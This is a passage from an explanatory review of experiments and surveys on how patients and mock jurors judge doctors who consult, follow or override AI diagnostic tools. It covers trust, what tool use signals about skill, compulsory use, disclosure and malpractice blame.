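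The wish for a separate second opinion makes sense statistically. Suppose a doctor and her software each miss 10 in every 100 detached retinas, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the doctor judges first and then acts when either she or the software detects a detachment, about one in 100 will be missed, compared with ten if she always follows the software. The real benefit would be smaller, because the doctor and the software may tend to make mistakes on the same images, and acting on every warning would also cause more false alarms.

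### Moderate and extensive use

A larger American experiment varied how much the doctor used AI but did not describe how she used it. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) asked 1,762 US adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and thinking of seeing Doctor M, who had average experience and expertise. One group read nothing about AI. The others read that Doctor M used AI, such as ChatGPT, not at all, moderately or extensively when evaluating symptoms and deciding on treatments.

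Participants rated their intention to seek help from the doctor on a five-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to 0–1. The average was 0.50 with no mention of AI, 0.63 when the doctor did not use AI, 0.34 with moderate use and about 0.30 with extensive use.

Moderate use lowered the intention to seek help by 0.16 compared with no mention of AI, and extensive use lowered it by only about 0.04 more. Chen and Cui had predicted that Republicans in particular would object more to extensive than to moderate use, but the averages among Republicans, 0.29 and 0.34, did not differ significantly. People seem to have reacted mainly to whether AI was involved in the diagnosis at all.

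These results are much harsher than those from Germany, where every average trust rating stayed above the midpoint. The wording may explain part of the difference. ChatGPT is a general product that patients can use at home, and a doctor who relies on it may look less professional than one who uses software built for retinal images. The words "moderately" and "extensively" also leave open whether Doctor M checks the answers, so a reader could easily picture a doctor who types in the symptoms and repeats the answer.

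Familiarity with AI may also matter. The penalty was smaller among participants who used AI more often in their daily lives. It appeared to be larger among those who said they knew more about AI, but that result was not statistically significant (*P* = .08).

### When the patient can see a disagreement

The stories about the eye doctor and Doctor M left out what the AI had concluded. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, 2025) reports an experiment that showed participants both the AI's conclusion and the doctor's. In April and May 2024, 1,606 US adults imagined having a lung cancer screening scan. They read the results in an electronic record and in a transcript of a follow-up conversation.

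The results described a small lump, or nodule, in the left lung. For a 7 mm nodule, the cancer risk was 1–2% and the advice was to repeat the scan in six months. For a 9 mm nodule, the risk was 5–15% and the advice was to have further imaging immediately. Participants read about a radiologist who worked alone, one whose reading matched the AI's, or one who saw a higher or lower risk than the AI did.

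| What the patient read | Radiologist's advice | Agreement with the advice (1 to 6) | Would recommend the radiologist (1 to 10) | Rating of the radiologist (1 to 10) | Chose the test the radiologist advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | Repeat scan in six months | 4.57 | 7.24 | 7.45 | 63% |
| Radiologist and AI agreed | Repeat scan in six months | 4.55 | 7.40 | 7.55 | 63% |
| Radiologist saw more risk than the AI | Further imaging now | 4.63 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 64% |
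| Radiologist saw less risk than the AI | Repeat scan in six months | 4.01 | 6.47 | 6.82 | 48% |

The radiologist who saw less risk than the AI scored significantly lower than the others on every measure. She gave the same findings and advice as the radiologist who worked alone and the one who agreed with the AI. Only the AI's reading differed, and that two-millimetre difference cut the share of people who chose the test she advised from 63% to 48%.

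It is harder to tell whether seeing more risk than the AI lowers a radiologist's score. The radiologist who did so scored as well as the one who worked alone, but she also recommended immediate imaging, which the other did not. No group read about a radiologist who worked alone and gave that advice. Such a radiologist might have scored even higher, in which case disagreeing with the AI did lower the score, but the experiment could not detect it.

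### Why only one direction was costly

This is probably partly because people find a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary scan. When neither the radiologist nor the AI recommended immediate imaging, about 37% of participants chose it anyway. That share rose to 52% when only the AI recommended it and to 64% when only the radiologist did, so participants gave more weight to the radiologist, but the AI's recommendation also influenced them.

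Madanay's team also asked participants about their general approach to medical care. About 40% were "maximizers", who prefer to take action and do everything possible. Another 19% were "minimizers", who prefer to wait and do only what is necessary, and the rest were neutral.

Compared with neutral participants, maximizers agreed 0.82 points more with the radiologist who saw more risk than the AI, and 0.47 points less with the one who saw less risk. Minimizers agreed 0.43 points less with the radiologist who saw more risk, but not significantly more with the one who saw less risk, even though she offered the lighter approach they usually prefer.

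The radiologist who saw more risk scored well on average, but maximizers liked her advice and minimizers disliked it. A doctor who knows that a patient prefers to avoid tests should not assume that overriding a tool to recommend more testing won't harm their relationship.

Madanay's team offers two possible reasons why minimizers did not favour the radiologist who saw less risk. They may have thought the AI more accurate and deferred to it whether its risk estimate was higher or lower than the radiologist's, which would mean that patients, like clinicians, can show automation bias. Or fear of cancer may have overridden their usual preference. The experiment did not test either explanation, and participants were not told how accurate the AI or the radiologist was. Patients trust AI more when the news is bad, according to an American Marketing Association summary of experiments by Gaczek and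 colleagues. That could also help explain why the AI's warning had such an effect.

### A chatbot in the role of the doctor

*When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an experiment led from Penn State, also studied disagreement. Its 135 participants talked about stress with a language model that played a doctor called Dr. Alex. According to Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, the researchers used a chatbot because it was impractical to have human doctors give so many people a consistent session.

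Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed. Agreement made the recommendation seem more credible but the doctor seem lazier. Disagreement made the medical advice seem more uncertain, and this uncertainty was associated with lower trust.

According to Penn State's account, disagreement made the doctor seem lazy. The journal abstract attributes this to agreement, and so does *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients’ Trust*, a conference abstract about the same experiment. The university's account is therefore probably wrong on this point.

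The experiment is weak evidence about human doctors because the effects depended on how human the chatbot seemed, and only a little more than half of participants thought it human-like. Its estimates are also imprecise, since only 135 people were split across at least two versions of the session. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a second opinion always helps a doctor's reputation. Dr. Alex gave a recommendation before consulting CareBot, as the eye doctor did in the sequential stories, but still seemed lazier when CareBot agreed.

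### Independent judgement or no AI

These results may mean that patients do not mind the tool as long as they can see the doctor thinking for herself. The strongest support comes from the German ratings, in which a diagnostic tool lowered trust when it could have swayed the doctor's opinion but caused no clear loss when she had already stated it. Schaffernak and colleagues reported that the order of reading also affected how laypeople judged a radiologist in an imagined malpractice case.

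The main evidence against this reading is that people were more willing to see Doctor M when they read that the doctor never used AI than when they read nothing about AI. If they cared only about the doctor's independence, this information should have made no difference. Chen and Cui conclude that patients still prefer purely human expertise.

But people who read nothing about AI may have suspected that Doctor M used it, since many doctors do. If so, the statement might have reassured those who read it that the doctor would not simply copy an answer, and their worry would be about independence after all. It might also have made AI sound like something a good doctor avoids. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because nobody read about a doctor who used AI only after reaching a diagnosis alone. The German experiment did include such a doctor, and people trusted her about as much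 as one who used no AI.

Public opinion surveys also suggest that people want a doctor in charge more than they want AI kept out. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a West Health and Gallup survey of 5,330 US adults, in which 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review.

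Respondents to the same survey hardly distinguished between degrees of reliance when a doctor was involved. Thompson reports that 53% were comfortable with AI reviewing their medical images if a doctor could override it, and 52% with a doctor doing so with some help from AI. The figure fell to 13% when no doctor was involved. The questions were general, though, and people may feel differently about a particular doctor who overrides a particular warning.

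In the lung scan experiment, the radiologist lost support when she saw less risk than the AI did, even though disagreeing clearly showed the patient that she had not copied it. If patients wanted only independent judgement, disagreeing should not have hurt her. Agreeing with the AI did not help either, since the radiologist whose reading matched the AI's scored about the same as the one who worked alone.

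Seeing that a doctor has made her own judgment therefore seems to reassure patients that she hasn't simply deferred to the software, but it doesn't reassure them that she is right. A patient who learns that the AI found a larger nodule has a new reason to think the radiologist is wrong, however carefully she examined the scan.

The German experiment also does not show how much of the benefit came from the doctor's independence and how much from the patient knowing about it, because the doctor who judged first also told the patient her opinion before looking at the AI's output. A doctor who forms her own view silently may be just as independent, but her patient cannot know this.

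### When a good override costs trust

A doctor who overrides a tool can therefore protect a patient from its mistake and still make him trust her less. If the radiologist is right that the nodule is 7 mm, waiting six months spares the patient unnecessary imaging and perhaps a biopsy. But once he knows that the AI measured 9 mm, he is less likely to accept her advice to wait.

The GP whose patient has a swollen calf could face the same problem. If she sends him home although the screen shows "DVT likely", she overrides the tool in the direction that reduced support for the radiologist. Ordering a scan would be easier to explain, even if she is confident that he has torn a muscle. Madanay's team warns that clinicians may feel pushed to agree with AI, or to recommend more than it does, to avoid bad reactions from patients. The experiment measured only the reactions of imagined patients, so it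 does not show that doctors give in to this pressure.

The doctor could avoid the reaction by not mentioning the disagreement, but the patient might want to know about it, and if both options are medically reasonable, silence would also take a choice away from him. If the doctor shows him both recommendations, he has to decide between a doctor and a machine without knowing which is more likely to be right.

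The Penn State researchers suggest, but have not tested, ways to soften the news. A doctor could say that one of her tools has highlighted some points and offer to look at them together with the patient. She could also explain why the tool might be wrong, for instance because its developers trained it mostly on people unlike him. If she takes the first approach, a patient who later learns that the AI had disagreed with her outright may feel misled.

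Forming a judgment before consulting the AI, and telling the patient so, may be the better-supported approach, at least for concerns about doctors copying the tool's answer. But it takes longer, and saving time is one of the main reasons for using AI. Schaffernak and colleagues also note that some clinicians may see a fixed order of work as a threat to their autonomy, or may hesitate to tell patients about conflicting results. If the software disagrees with an opinion the doctor has already given the patient, she has to explain why she has or has not changed her mind.

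## Does compulsory use change what patients infer about the doctor?

Compulsory use could change what patients infer, because they can't learn anything about a doctor from the use of a tool the doctor has to use. However, no published experiment appears to have compared a doctor who chose a tool with one who had to use it. In the closest experiment, which involved an imagined leg scan, people thought a technician was more expert when AI checked his work automatically than when he asked for its help. That result fits the theory, but other explanations are possible. Compulsory use could also make the doctor seem to be acting for a hospital or an insurer.

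### What a patient can learn from a consultation

Arkes and colleagues thought patients saw a doctor's use of a tool as a sign of lower ability. Healthcare Economist's *Physicians who use DSS lose prestige in their patients' eyes* (2008) suggested that doctors might be wise to refuse such tools to build their reputation. Inferring lower ability from tool use makes sense only if doctors can choose whether to use the tools and less able doctors use them more.

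Suppose half of all doctors are highly skilled and consulting the tool is optional. For a swollen calf, 20% of the skilled doctors consult it, compared with 60% of the rest. Out of 100 doctors, 10 skilled ones and 30 others consult it. A patient who knows these rates and sees his doctor open the tool should estimate a 25% chance (10 in 40) that she is highly skilled. If she doesn't open it, his estimate should be about 67% (40 in 60). If every doctor has to consult the tool, his estimate should stay at 50% when she opens it.

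| Rule and habits | Skilled doctors who consult | Other doctors who consult | Chance of high skill if she consults | Chance of high skill if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, skilled doctors consult less | 20% | 60% | 25% | 67% |
| Optional, both groups consult equally | 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Optional, skilled doctors consult more | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Mandate to consult | 100% | 100% | 50% | No such doctors |

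How much a consultation should change a patient's view of a doctor depends only on the ratio between the rates at which skilled and less skilled doctors consult the tool. If skilled doctors are a third as likely to consult, seeing a consultation cuts the odds that the doctor is highly skilled to a third, for example from 1:1 to 1:3. If they are three times as likely to consult, the odds triple, and the patient should think better of a doctor who uses the tool. That could happen if skilled doctors are better at recognising difficult cases. A mandate would then remove the credit that doctors would otherwise get for consulting.

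If patients reason in this way, a mandate cannot raise doctors' average standing. In the first row, it raises the standing of the 40 doctors who would have consulted the tool anyway from 25% to 50% and lowers that of the other 60 from 67% to 50%, so the average stays at 50%. Most of the doctors who lose standing are skilled, so the mandate shifts standing from skilled doctors as a group to less skilled ones.

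Patients also have to know about the mandate. A patient who doesn't will see his doctor consult the tool, assume she chose to, and put the chance that she is skilled at 25%. Since every doctor now consults it, he would judge them all this way. A mandate that hospitals introduced without telling patients could therefore make the reputational problem worse.

### Do skilled doctors hold back?

*Conspicuous by Its Absence* (Dai and Singh, 2020) presents a mathematical model of a doctor who can rely on her own judgement or order a test, which could be a conventional one or an AI tool. The test reveals the patient's true condition but costs him money or causes him trouble. The doctor cares about the patient and about her reputation among other doctors, who see whether she orders the test but not how skilled she is.

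The test has the same drawbacks for the patient whoever orders it, but it adds less to the judgement of a skilled doctor, who is more often right without it. She can therefore skip it to show her skill, while a less skilled doctor would harm her patients too much by doing the same. In the model, this is the only stable pattern in which the two kinds of doctor behave differently, and it holds only when reputation matters moderately to them. A skilled doctor who cares very little about reputation has no reason to skip a useful test, and when reputation matters a great deal, less skilled doctors skip it too.

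Some of the tests that the skilled doctor skips would have been worth doing. Paying doctors to test, or making them fear lawsuits if they don't, can increase this undertesting when finding a disease does little to help the patient. The pressure gives less skilled doctors more reason to test, so fewer of them imitate the skilled ones, and a skipped test becomes a more reliable sign of skill. Dai and Singh did not model a mandate, but their result suggests that encouragement without compulsion could strengthen the inference that a doctor who skips a test is skilled, whereas a full mandate would remove it.

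Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, tested a similar idea with 300 online participants in a market game played for money. Each group had three "experts" and three clients. One expert could diagnose a client's problem correctly 75% of the time and the other two only 50%, but clients didn't know which was which. After ten rounds, experts in half the groups could rent an algorithm that raised their accuracy to 90% if they used it properly. Clients saw who had rented it and paid more for treatment from those experts.

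Over the next 15 rounds, the less able experts rented the algorithm 73% of the time and the more able ones 45%. Price does not seem to explain the gap. In the remaining groups, experts could pay the same amount to raise their own skill to 90%, which left no difference in ability to reveal. Both types paid about equally often. In a second experiment, the gap disappeared when experts had only one round left and so no reputation to build.

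A client who knew the two rates should have lowered their estimate of the chance that an expert who rented the algorithm was the able one from 33% to about 24%. Yet clients were no more likely to leave an expert who had rented it. They were about 22 percentage points more likely to leave after a treatment too weak to solve their problem. The able experts apparently protected themselves against a judgement that clients did not act on. Real patients may be more suspicious than the players, or they may also care mostly about whether they get better.

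### A technician and an AI that checks his work

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether choice matters in medicine. They asked 166 people to watch a video and imagine having an ultrasound scan for a suspected deep vein thrombosis. A technician had to produce images good enough to send to a specialist. At two points, he checked his work against a reference book, asked an AI system to check it, or received an automatic check from an AI that monitored the whole scan. Half the participants saw him make and correct a mistake at both points, and the rest saw none. The scan always succeeded.

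| Average rating of the technician (1 to 7) | Looked in a book | Asked the AI | AI checked automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise, all participants | 4.61 | 4.99 | 5.71 |
| Expertise, no mistakes | 4.78 | 5.41 | 6.17 |
| Expertise, two corrected mistakes | 4.43 | 4.57 | 5.26 |
| Likely to use him again, no mistakes | 4.59 | 4.67 | 6.21 |
| Likely to use him again, two corrected mistakes | 4.07 | 4.26 | 4.86 |

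The technician's expertise rating was about 1.1 points higher when checking was automatic than when he used the book, and 0.7 points higher than when he asked the AI. Chance could not easily explain either gap, but it could explain the smaller one between asking the AI and using the book. The signalling argument can account for this pattern, because a technician who stops to ask shows that he has doubts, whereas an automatic check is no evidence of how confident he is.

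Kim and colleagues interpret the result as a benefit of automatic oversight rather than a penalty for asking, since the technician who asked the AI was rated no lower than the one who had no AI. But the technician without AI also stopped to look something up. No participant saw a technician who worked without any help, so we can't tell from the ratings whether automatic checking raised them or asking and looking things up both lowered them. Participants may also have thought that constant monitoring made the scan more careful and given the technician some of the credit.

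Participants disagreed about what it meant for the technician to ask the AI. Among the 27 who saw him ask and make no mistakes, 14 rated their likelihood of using him again at 6 or 7, while 7 rated it at 1 or 2. Some participants wrote that asking suggested inexperience or dependence, and others called it careful or conscientious. They seem to have held different beliefs about which kind of technician asks. The researchers treat the comments as anecdotal because only a few people left any.

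The check was automatic but was not presented as compulsory, since participants were not told whether the technician had chosen to switch it on or could ignore it. The AI was also always right, so they never saw him follow bad advice or waste time on a false alarm. The technician produced images rather than diagnoses, and people may expect more independence from a doctor.

The comparisons between pairs of conditions were exploratory, and fewer than 30 people watched each version of the video. In an earlier experiment with 157 participants, the same three arrangements produced no clear difference in the perceived expertise of academic advisers. The benefit of automatic checking may therefore depend on the task.

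When software must check every decision, a doctor no longer looks weak for asking, but her patients may see her corrected more often, which could embarrass her. Even with the automatic AI, participants rated the technician's expertise almost a point lower when they saw him correct two mistakes.

### When the doctor leaves the tool alone

If people see consulting a tool as a sign of low skill, they should rate a doctor who has a tool but does not consult it as more skilled. Pezzo, Nash and colleagues tested this in *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid* (2021), using stories about a physician or a car mechanic. Some participants read that the physician or mechanic had a computerised aid but did not consult it, and others read nothing about an aid. Not consulting the aid had no significant effect on ratings of the physician's competence, whether the case ended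 well or badly. Participants rated the mechanic as more competent for not consulting it, but only when the outcome was bad.

In a second experiment, the outcome was always bad, and participants learned that the aid was more accurate than the physician. They still rated a physician who had not consulted it no lower than one whose story mentioned no aid. Ratings were lower when the physician had not consulted the aid because he distrusted it, and higher when it was because he believed he already knew what result it would give.

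These results fit poorly with the simple signalling argument, which predicts that people will think better of a doctor who doesn't use the tool. They suggest that people also consider a doctor's reasons. A mandate gives her a reason to consult the tool that is unrelated to her ability. Pezzo's team did not test that reason, so it is unclear whether "I have to run this for every patient" would satisfy people as well as "I already know what it will say".

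The second experiment also suggests a drawback of compulsory use. The physician who consulted the aid was rated highly when he followed its advice but poorly when he ignored it. If the tool is optional, a confident GP can choose not to use it and apparently lose little. But if she must consult it and its advice conflicts with her judgment, she has to follow it or be seen to override it. Compulsory use may therefore shift patients' attention from whether she used the tool to how she responded to its advice.

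### What would remain under a mandate

A mandate can remove only the part of the penalty that comes from the doctor's apparent choice to use AI. Reis and colleagues found that people rated a doctor as less competent even when she used AI for paperwork. If people mark a doctor down for any connection with AI, most of the penalty could remain even if diagnostic tools were compulsory.

Reif (2024) reports experiments in which people judged workers in other workplaces who had help from AI or from other sources. Because AI reduces the effort and ability needed for a good result, observers can't tell how much credit the worker deserves, and they infer low competence and low motivation. A mandate might stop patients from inferring that a doctor is lazy, since she did not choose the easier route, but they would still not know how much of the diagnosis was hers.

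Suppose half of doctors are skilled, and that without a tool skilled doctors are right 90% of the time and the rest 70%. A correct diagnosis then raises the chance that a doctor is skilled from 50% to 56%. If a compulsory tool makes every doctor right 90% of the time, a correct diagnosis leaves the chance at 50%. Patients would be better off because more of them would get the right diagnosis. But they would find it harder to identify skilled doctors, and those doctors would lose a way to prove their skill.

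Under a mandate to consult AI, doctors could also no longer honestly advertise that they work without it. In Chen and Cui's experiment, people were most willing to see a doctor who did not use AI at all.

The penalty may be smaller in a consultation than in a written story. *The impact of a diagnostic decision support system on the consultation* (Porat, Delaney and Kostopoulou, 2017) compared simulated GP visits with and without a tool built into the electronic record. People trained to play patients were about equally satisfied with both. If real patients barely react to the tool, it does little damage to the doctor's reputation for a mandate to undo. The study did not examine whether the GPs' use of the tool seemed voluntary.

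### The doctor as somebody else's agent

According to Kim and colleagues, trust in physicians involves expectations of honesty, confidentiality and loyalty to the patient's interests, as well as competence. The signalling argument concerns only competence, and a mandate that protected a doctor's reputation for skill could still damage her reputation for loyalty.

The GP might tell the man with the sore calf that he can't have a scan because the practice requires her to follow the score. That would give him no reason to think she is bad at diagnosis, but he might suspect that the practice or an insurer wrote the rule to save money and that she is enforcing it against her own judgement. A rule that only requires her to consult the score should arouse less suspicion, since she can still decide in his favour. Suspicion should also depend on who made the rule. In the experiment by Bracic and colleagues,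 approval by a drug regulator made people more likely to choose a visit with AI, but a regulator does not profit from refusing a scan.

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that AI systems are not proper objects of trust on any familiar account of trust. It adds that if these systems come to outperform clinicians, they are likely to replace clinicians as the authority on a patient's condition. Patients who must then rely on AI for medical decisions would have fewer trusting relationships with their doctors.

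The argument is more persuasive when doctors must follow the tool than when they must only consult it, because consulting leaves the decision with someone the patient can trust. It is also only a prediction about how patients behave. In the scan experiment, automatic checking did not significantly change how participants rated the technician's integrity or benevolence, and both average ratings were slightly higher with it than without AI. But no hospital or insurer appeared in the video, so participants had little reason to question whose interests the technician served. A better test would keep the tool and the diagnosis the same and vary whether the doctor, a safety regulator or an insurer decided that the doctor should use the tool.

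### Telling patients and letting them refuse

The signalling argument depends on patients knowing about the tool, but doctors may prefer not to mention it. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of how physicians responded to an AI tool, all the participants stressed that keeping patients' trust was important. For at least one, this could mean obscuring the use of the tool. A public mandate might weaken the motive to obscure it, because a doctor has less to hide when all her colleagues use the same software.

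Kim and colleagues suggest that doctors could sometimes tell a patient that AI contributed to his care without telling him who started the check, provided they don't hide anything relevant to his decision. They also cite disagreement among ethicists about disclosing AI use. Joshua Hatherley rejects a duty to disclose every use of machine learning. Susannah Rose and Devora Shapiro propose several levels of notification and consent, depending on factors such as clinical risk and how independently the AI acts.

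Hiding who started the check would spare a doctor the suspicion that she needed help, but it would also deny a conscientious doctor credit from patients who admire careful checking. Under a mandate, the doctor could truthfully tell patients that everyone has to run the tool.

Many patients might want to refuse AI. The website hrimtech reports a survey by Ohio State University's medical centre in which 42% of Americans were open to AI in their care in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024. Powers Health's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026), which apparently describes the same survey of 1,007 people, reports that 62% used AI to help them understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care. Reluctance to have AI in a clinic therefore does not always come from unfamiliarity with it.

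*Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* reports that most people in Longoni and Bonezzi's research preferred a human provider even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis. But neither that preference nor a general question about being open to AI shows how many patients would turn down a tool that only their doctor sees.

A rule that requires doctors to use a tool also binds their patients, unless patients can opt out. Allowing this need not lead patients to once again judge a doctor's skill by whether she uses the tool, because the patient would make that choice. It would do so if doctors who wanted to look skilled began encouraging patients to opt out.

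## Whom do patients and jurors blame when the decision was wrong?

In experiments, people blame a doctor most when she overrode a tool that turned out to be right. If she followed a tool that turned out to be wrong, they blame her about as much as a doctor who had no tool, or less. People hold a hospital more responsible for harm when AI played a part in it, though less so if a doctor worked closely with the AI. Almost all of this evidence comes from people judging invented cases, and in the most realistic mock trial the tool made no difference to the verdict.

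### Four ways a decision can turn out

A tool can be right or wrong, and a clinician can follow it or override it. The table shows these four combinations for the GP and the swollen calf.

| Case | What happens | Whom people blame |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, GP follows | The screen shows "DVT likely", she orders a scan and finds the clot | Usually nobody |
| Tool right, GP overrides | The screen shows "DVT likely", she sends him home and the clot reaches his lungs | The GP, more than in any other case |
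| Tool wrong, GP follows | The score is low and the blood test negative, so she skips the scan and misses a clot | The GP, but no more than if she had no tool, and perhaps less |
| Tool wrong, GP overrides | The screen shows "DVT likely", she sends him home and he has only torn a muscle | Usually nobody, though he may trust her less |

Jurors mostly see the two middle cases, because a patient needs an injury before he can sue.

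Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, gave 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates stories about a doctor that ended badly. Depending on the story, the doctor had agreed with a computerised aid, followed it against his own opinion, rejected it in favour of his own opinion, or used no aid. Participants found him less at fault if he had agreed with the aid or followed it than if he had used none. If he had rejected it, they found him about as much at fault as if he had used none.

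Participants therefore treated a doctor who deferred to the computer against his own judgement more leniently than one who trusted himself. The medical students were less harsh than the undergraduates, but they accurately predicted the undergraduates' answers, which suggests that future doctors expect this reaction from the public.

### A harmful dose of chemotherapy

Some legal scholars argued that a doctor who followed AI advice to depart from standard care would increase her legal risk, because malpractice law tends to favour standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this argument with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults.

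Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor received a dosage recommendation from an approved AI system that the hospital used routinely. The AI recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating meant less liability.

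When the AI recommended the standard dose, a doctor who accepted the advice scored 5.77 and one who rejected it scored 3.87. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, the scores were 5.09 for accepting and 4.55 for rejecting. Rejecting unusual advice in favour of standard care therefore gave the doctor no protection, since she scored slightly lower than a doctor who followed the AI and gave five times the usual dose.

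Across the four versions, following the AI raised the rating by an average of about 1.2 points, and giving the standard dose raised it by about 0.7. Tobia's team considered whether these averages combined two groups, one that cared only about the AI and one that cared only about standard care. The ratings did not split into two clusters, and 77% of participants rated both considerations at or above the midpoint for importance.

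The design crossed the AI's advice with the doctor's response, but it did not separately vary whether the AI was right. The treatment always caused harm, so the AI was wrong whenever the doctor followed it and right whenever she overrode it. The experiment therefore compares the two middle rows of the table and cannot show how people judge a doctor who overrides bad advice.

The researchers excluded about a third of the people who completed the survey, nearly all for failing comprehension checks. The results held when they included everyone.

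### The same case in Germany

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the independent medical experts whom German courts routinely appoint and whose opinions often decide a malpractice case. The German adults helped show whether any difference between the US adults and the physicians came from nationality or profession.

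| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, overrode | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, overrode | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The article prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, but its other figures imply 6.07.

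All three new groups rated the doctor as significantly more reasonable when she followed standard advice than when she overrode it. When the advice was non-standard, no group clearly favoured either choice. Tacconelli and colleagues call the two choices statistically equivalent, but their test only ruled out differences larger than half a standard deviation. Among US adults, that threshold is about 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.71-point benefit of following standard advice. The confidence interval for US adults is more informative, running from 0.14 points in favour of overriding to 0.41 points in favour of following.

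The American result was in the same direction but smaller, with the benefit of following standard advice falling from 1.90 points to 0.71. People may have become less impressed by AI between 2020 and 2023, but the wording of the question also changed slightly. The researchers excluded nearly half of the 2,291 American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks. The smaller figure is probably the safer guide to current opinion because it is more recent.

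The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople. They also gave almost the same rating to a doctor who followed the AI, whichever dose it recommended. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that physicians, like laypeople, considered both the AI's advice and standard care. But the effect of standard care was not statistically significant among the physicians, so they may have cared mainly about whether the doctor followed the AI, though a sample of 248 is too small to settle this.

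### A missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

The chemotherapy studies did not include a doctor without AI, so they cannot show whether having the tool helps or harms a doctor's defence. Researchers from Brown University, Seton Hall University's law school and two other institutions included that comparison in a 2025 experiment. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people acted as jurors in a case about a missed brain bleed and 682 in a case about a missed cancer. Each read one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many sided with the plaintiff (the patient or the patient's family).

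| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors knew that 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and jurors knew that half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI found what the radiologist had missed, support for the plaintiff clearly rose, by 16.6 percentage points in the bleed case and 13.5 in the cancer case. When the AI missed it too, support fell by only 6.3 and 1.7 points, and chance could explain both decreases.

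This differs from Pezzo and Pezzo's 2006 result. In both studies, participants blamed a doctor who overrode the tool more than one who agreed with it. In 2006, they blamed a doctor without a tool about as much as the one who overrode it, but in 2025 the blame for a doctor without a tool was closer to that for the one who agreed. If overriding a tool brings no more blame than not having one, as in 2006, requiring doctors to consult a tool does not weaken their defence. On the 2025 figures, it would weaken the defence of any doctor who misses something the tool finds. Neither study varied whether the doctor had to use the tool.

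In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people tend to see AI as magic that gets everything right. He thinks they become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they know that it makes mistakes. The bleed case supports this explanation, because the penalty for disagreeing with the AI disappeared when jurors learned that half its alerts were false.

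The evidence from the cancer case is weaker. Knowing the error rates lowered support for the plaintiff by 5.6 points when the AI had found the cancer and by 7.1 when it had not. About 136 people read each version, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that jurors may have thought the two illnesses and their outcomes differed in severity.

The 1% figure may also have helped the radiologist because jurors could reasonably conclude that a bleed was hard to see if an AI that rarely misses bleeds had missed it. This explanation implies that jurors would blame her more if the AI were less reliable, whereas Bernstein's implies that they would blame her the same or less. The researchers tested only one rate of each kind, so they could not determine which explanation was right.

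### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether the order of work affects blame. In the experiment, reported in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 282 adults judged another missed brain bleed. A 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke had a scan to rule out bleeding before receiving t-PA, a drug that could make a bleed worse. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

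In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, then read it again with the AI's result and reached the same conclusion. With a single reading, 106 of 142 people (about 75%) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) with two readings. One sentence in AJMC's report reverses this finding, but the counts make the direction clear.

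In the 2025 experiment, the second reading reduced blame to about the level for a radiologist without AI. This fits the German eye-doctor experiments, in which people trusted a doctor more if she gave her own opinion before seeing the software's diagnosis. But the radiologist who read the scan twice also did more work, and jurors may have rewarded the extra care. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a version in which the radiologist reads the scan twice with the AI's result on screen both times.

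In an interview, AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said each practice would have to weigh the extra time it takes to read twice against the lower legal risk. It is unknown whether a second reading reduces blame when the AI misses the abnormality too.

### When people judge the hospital

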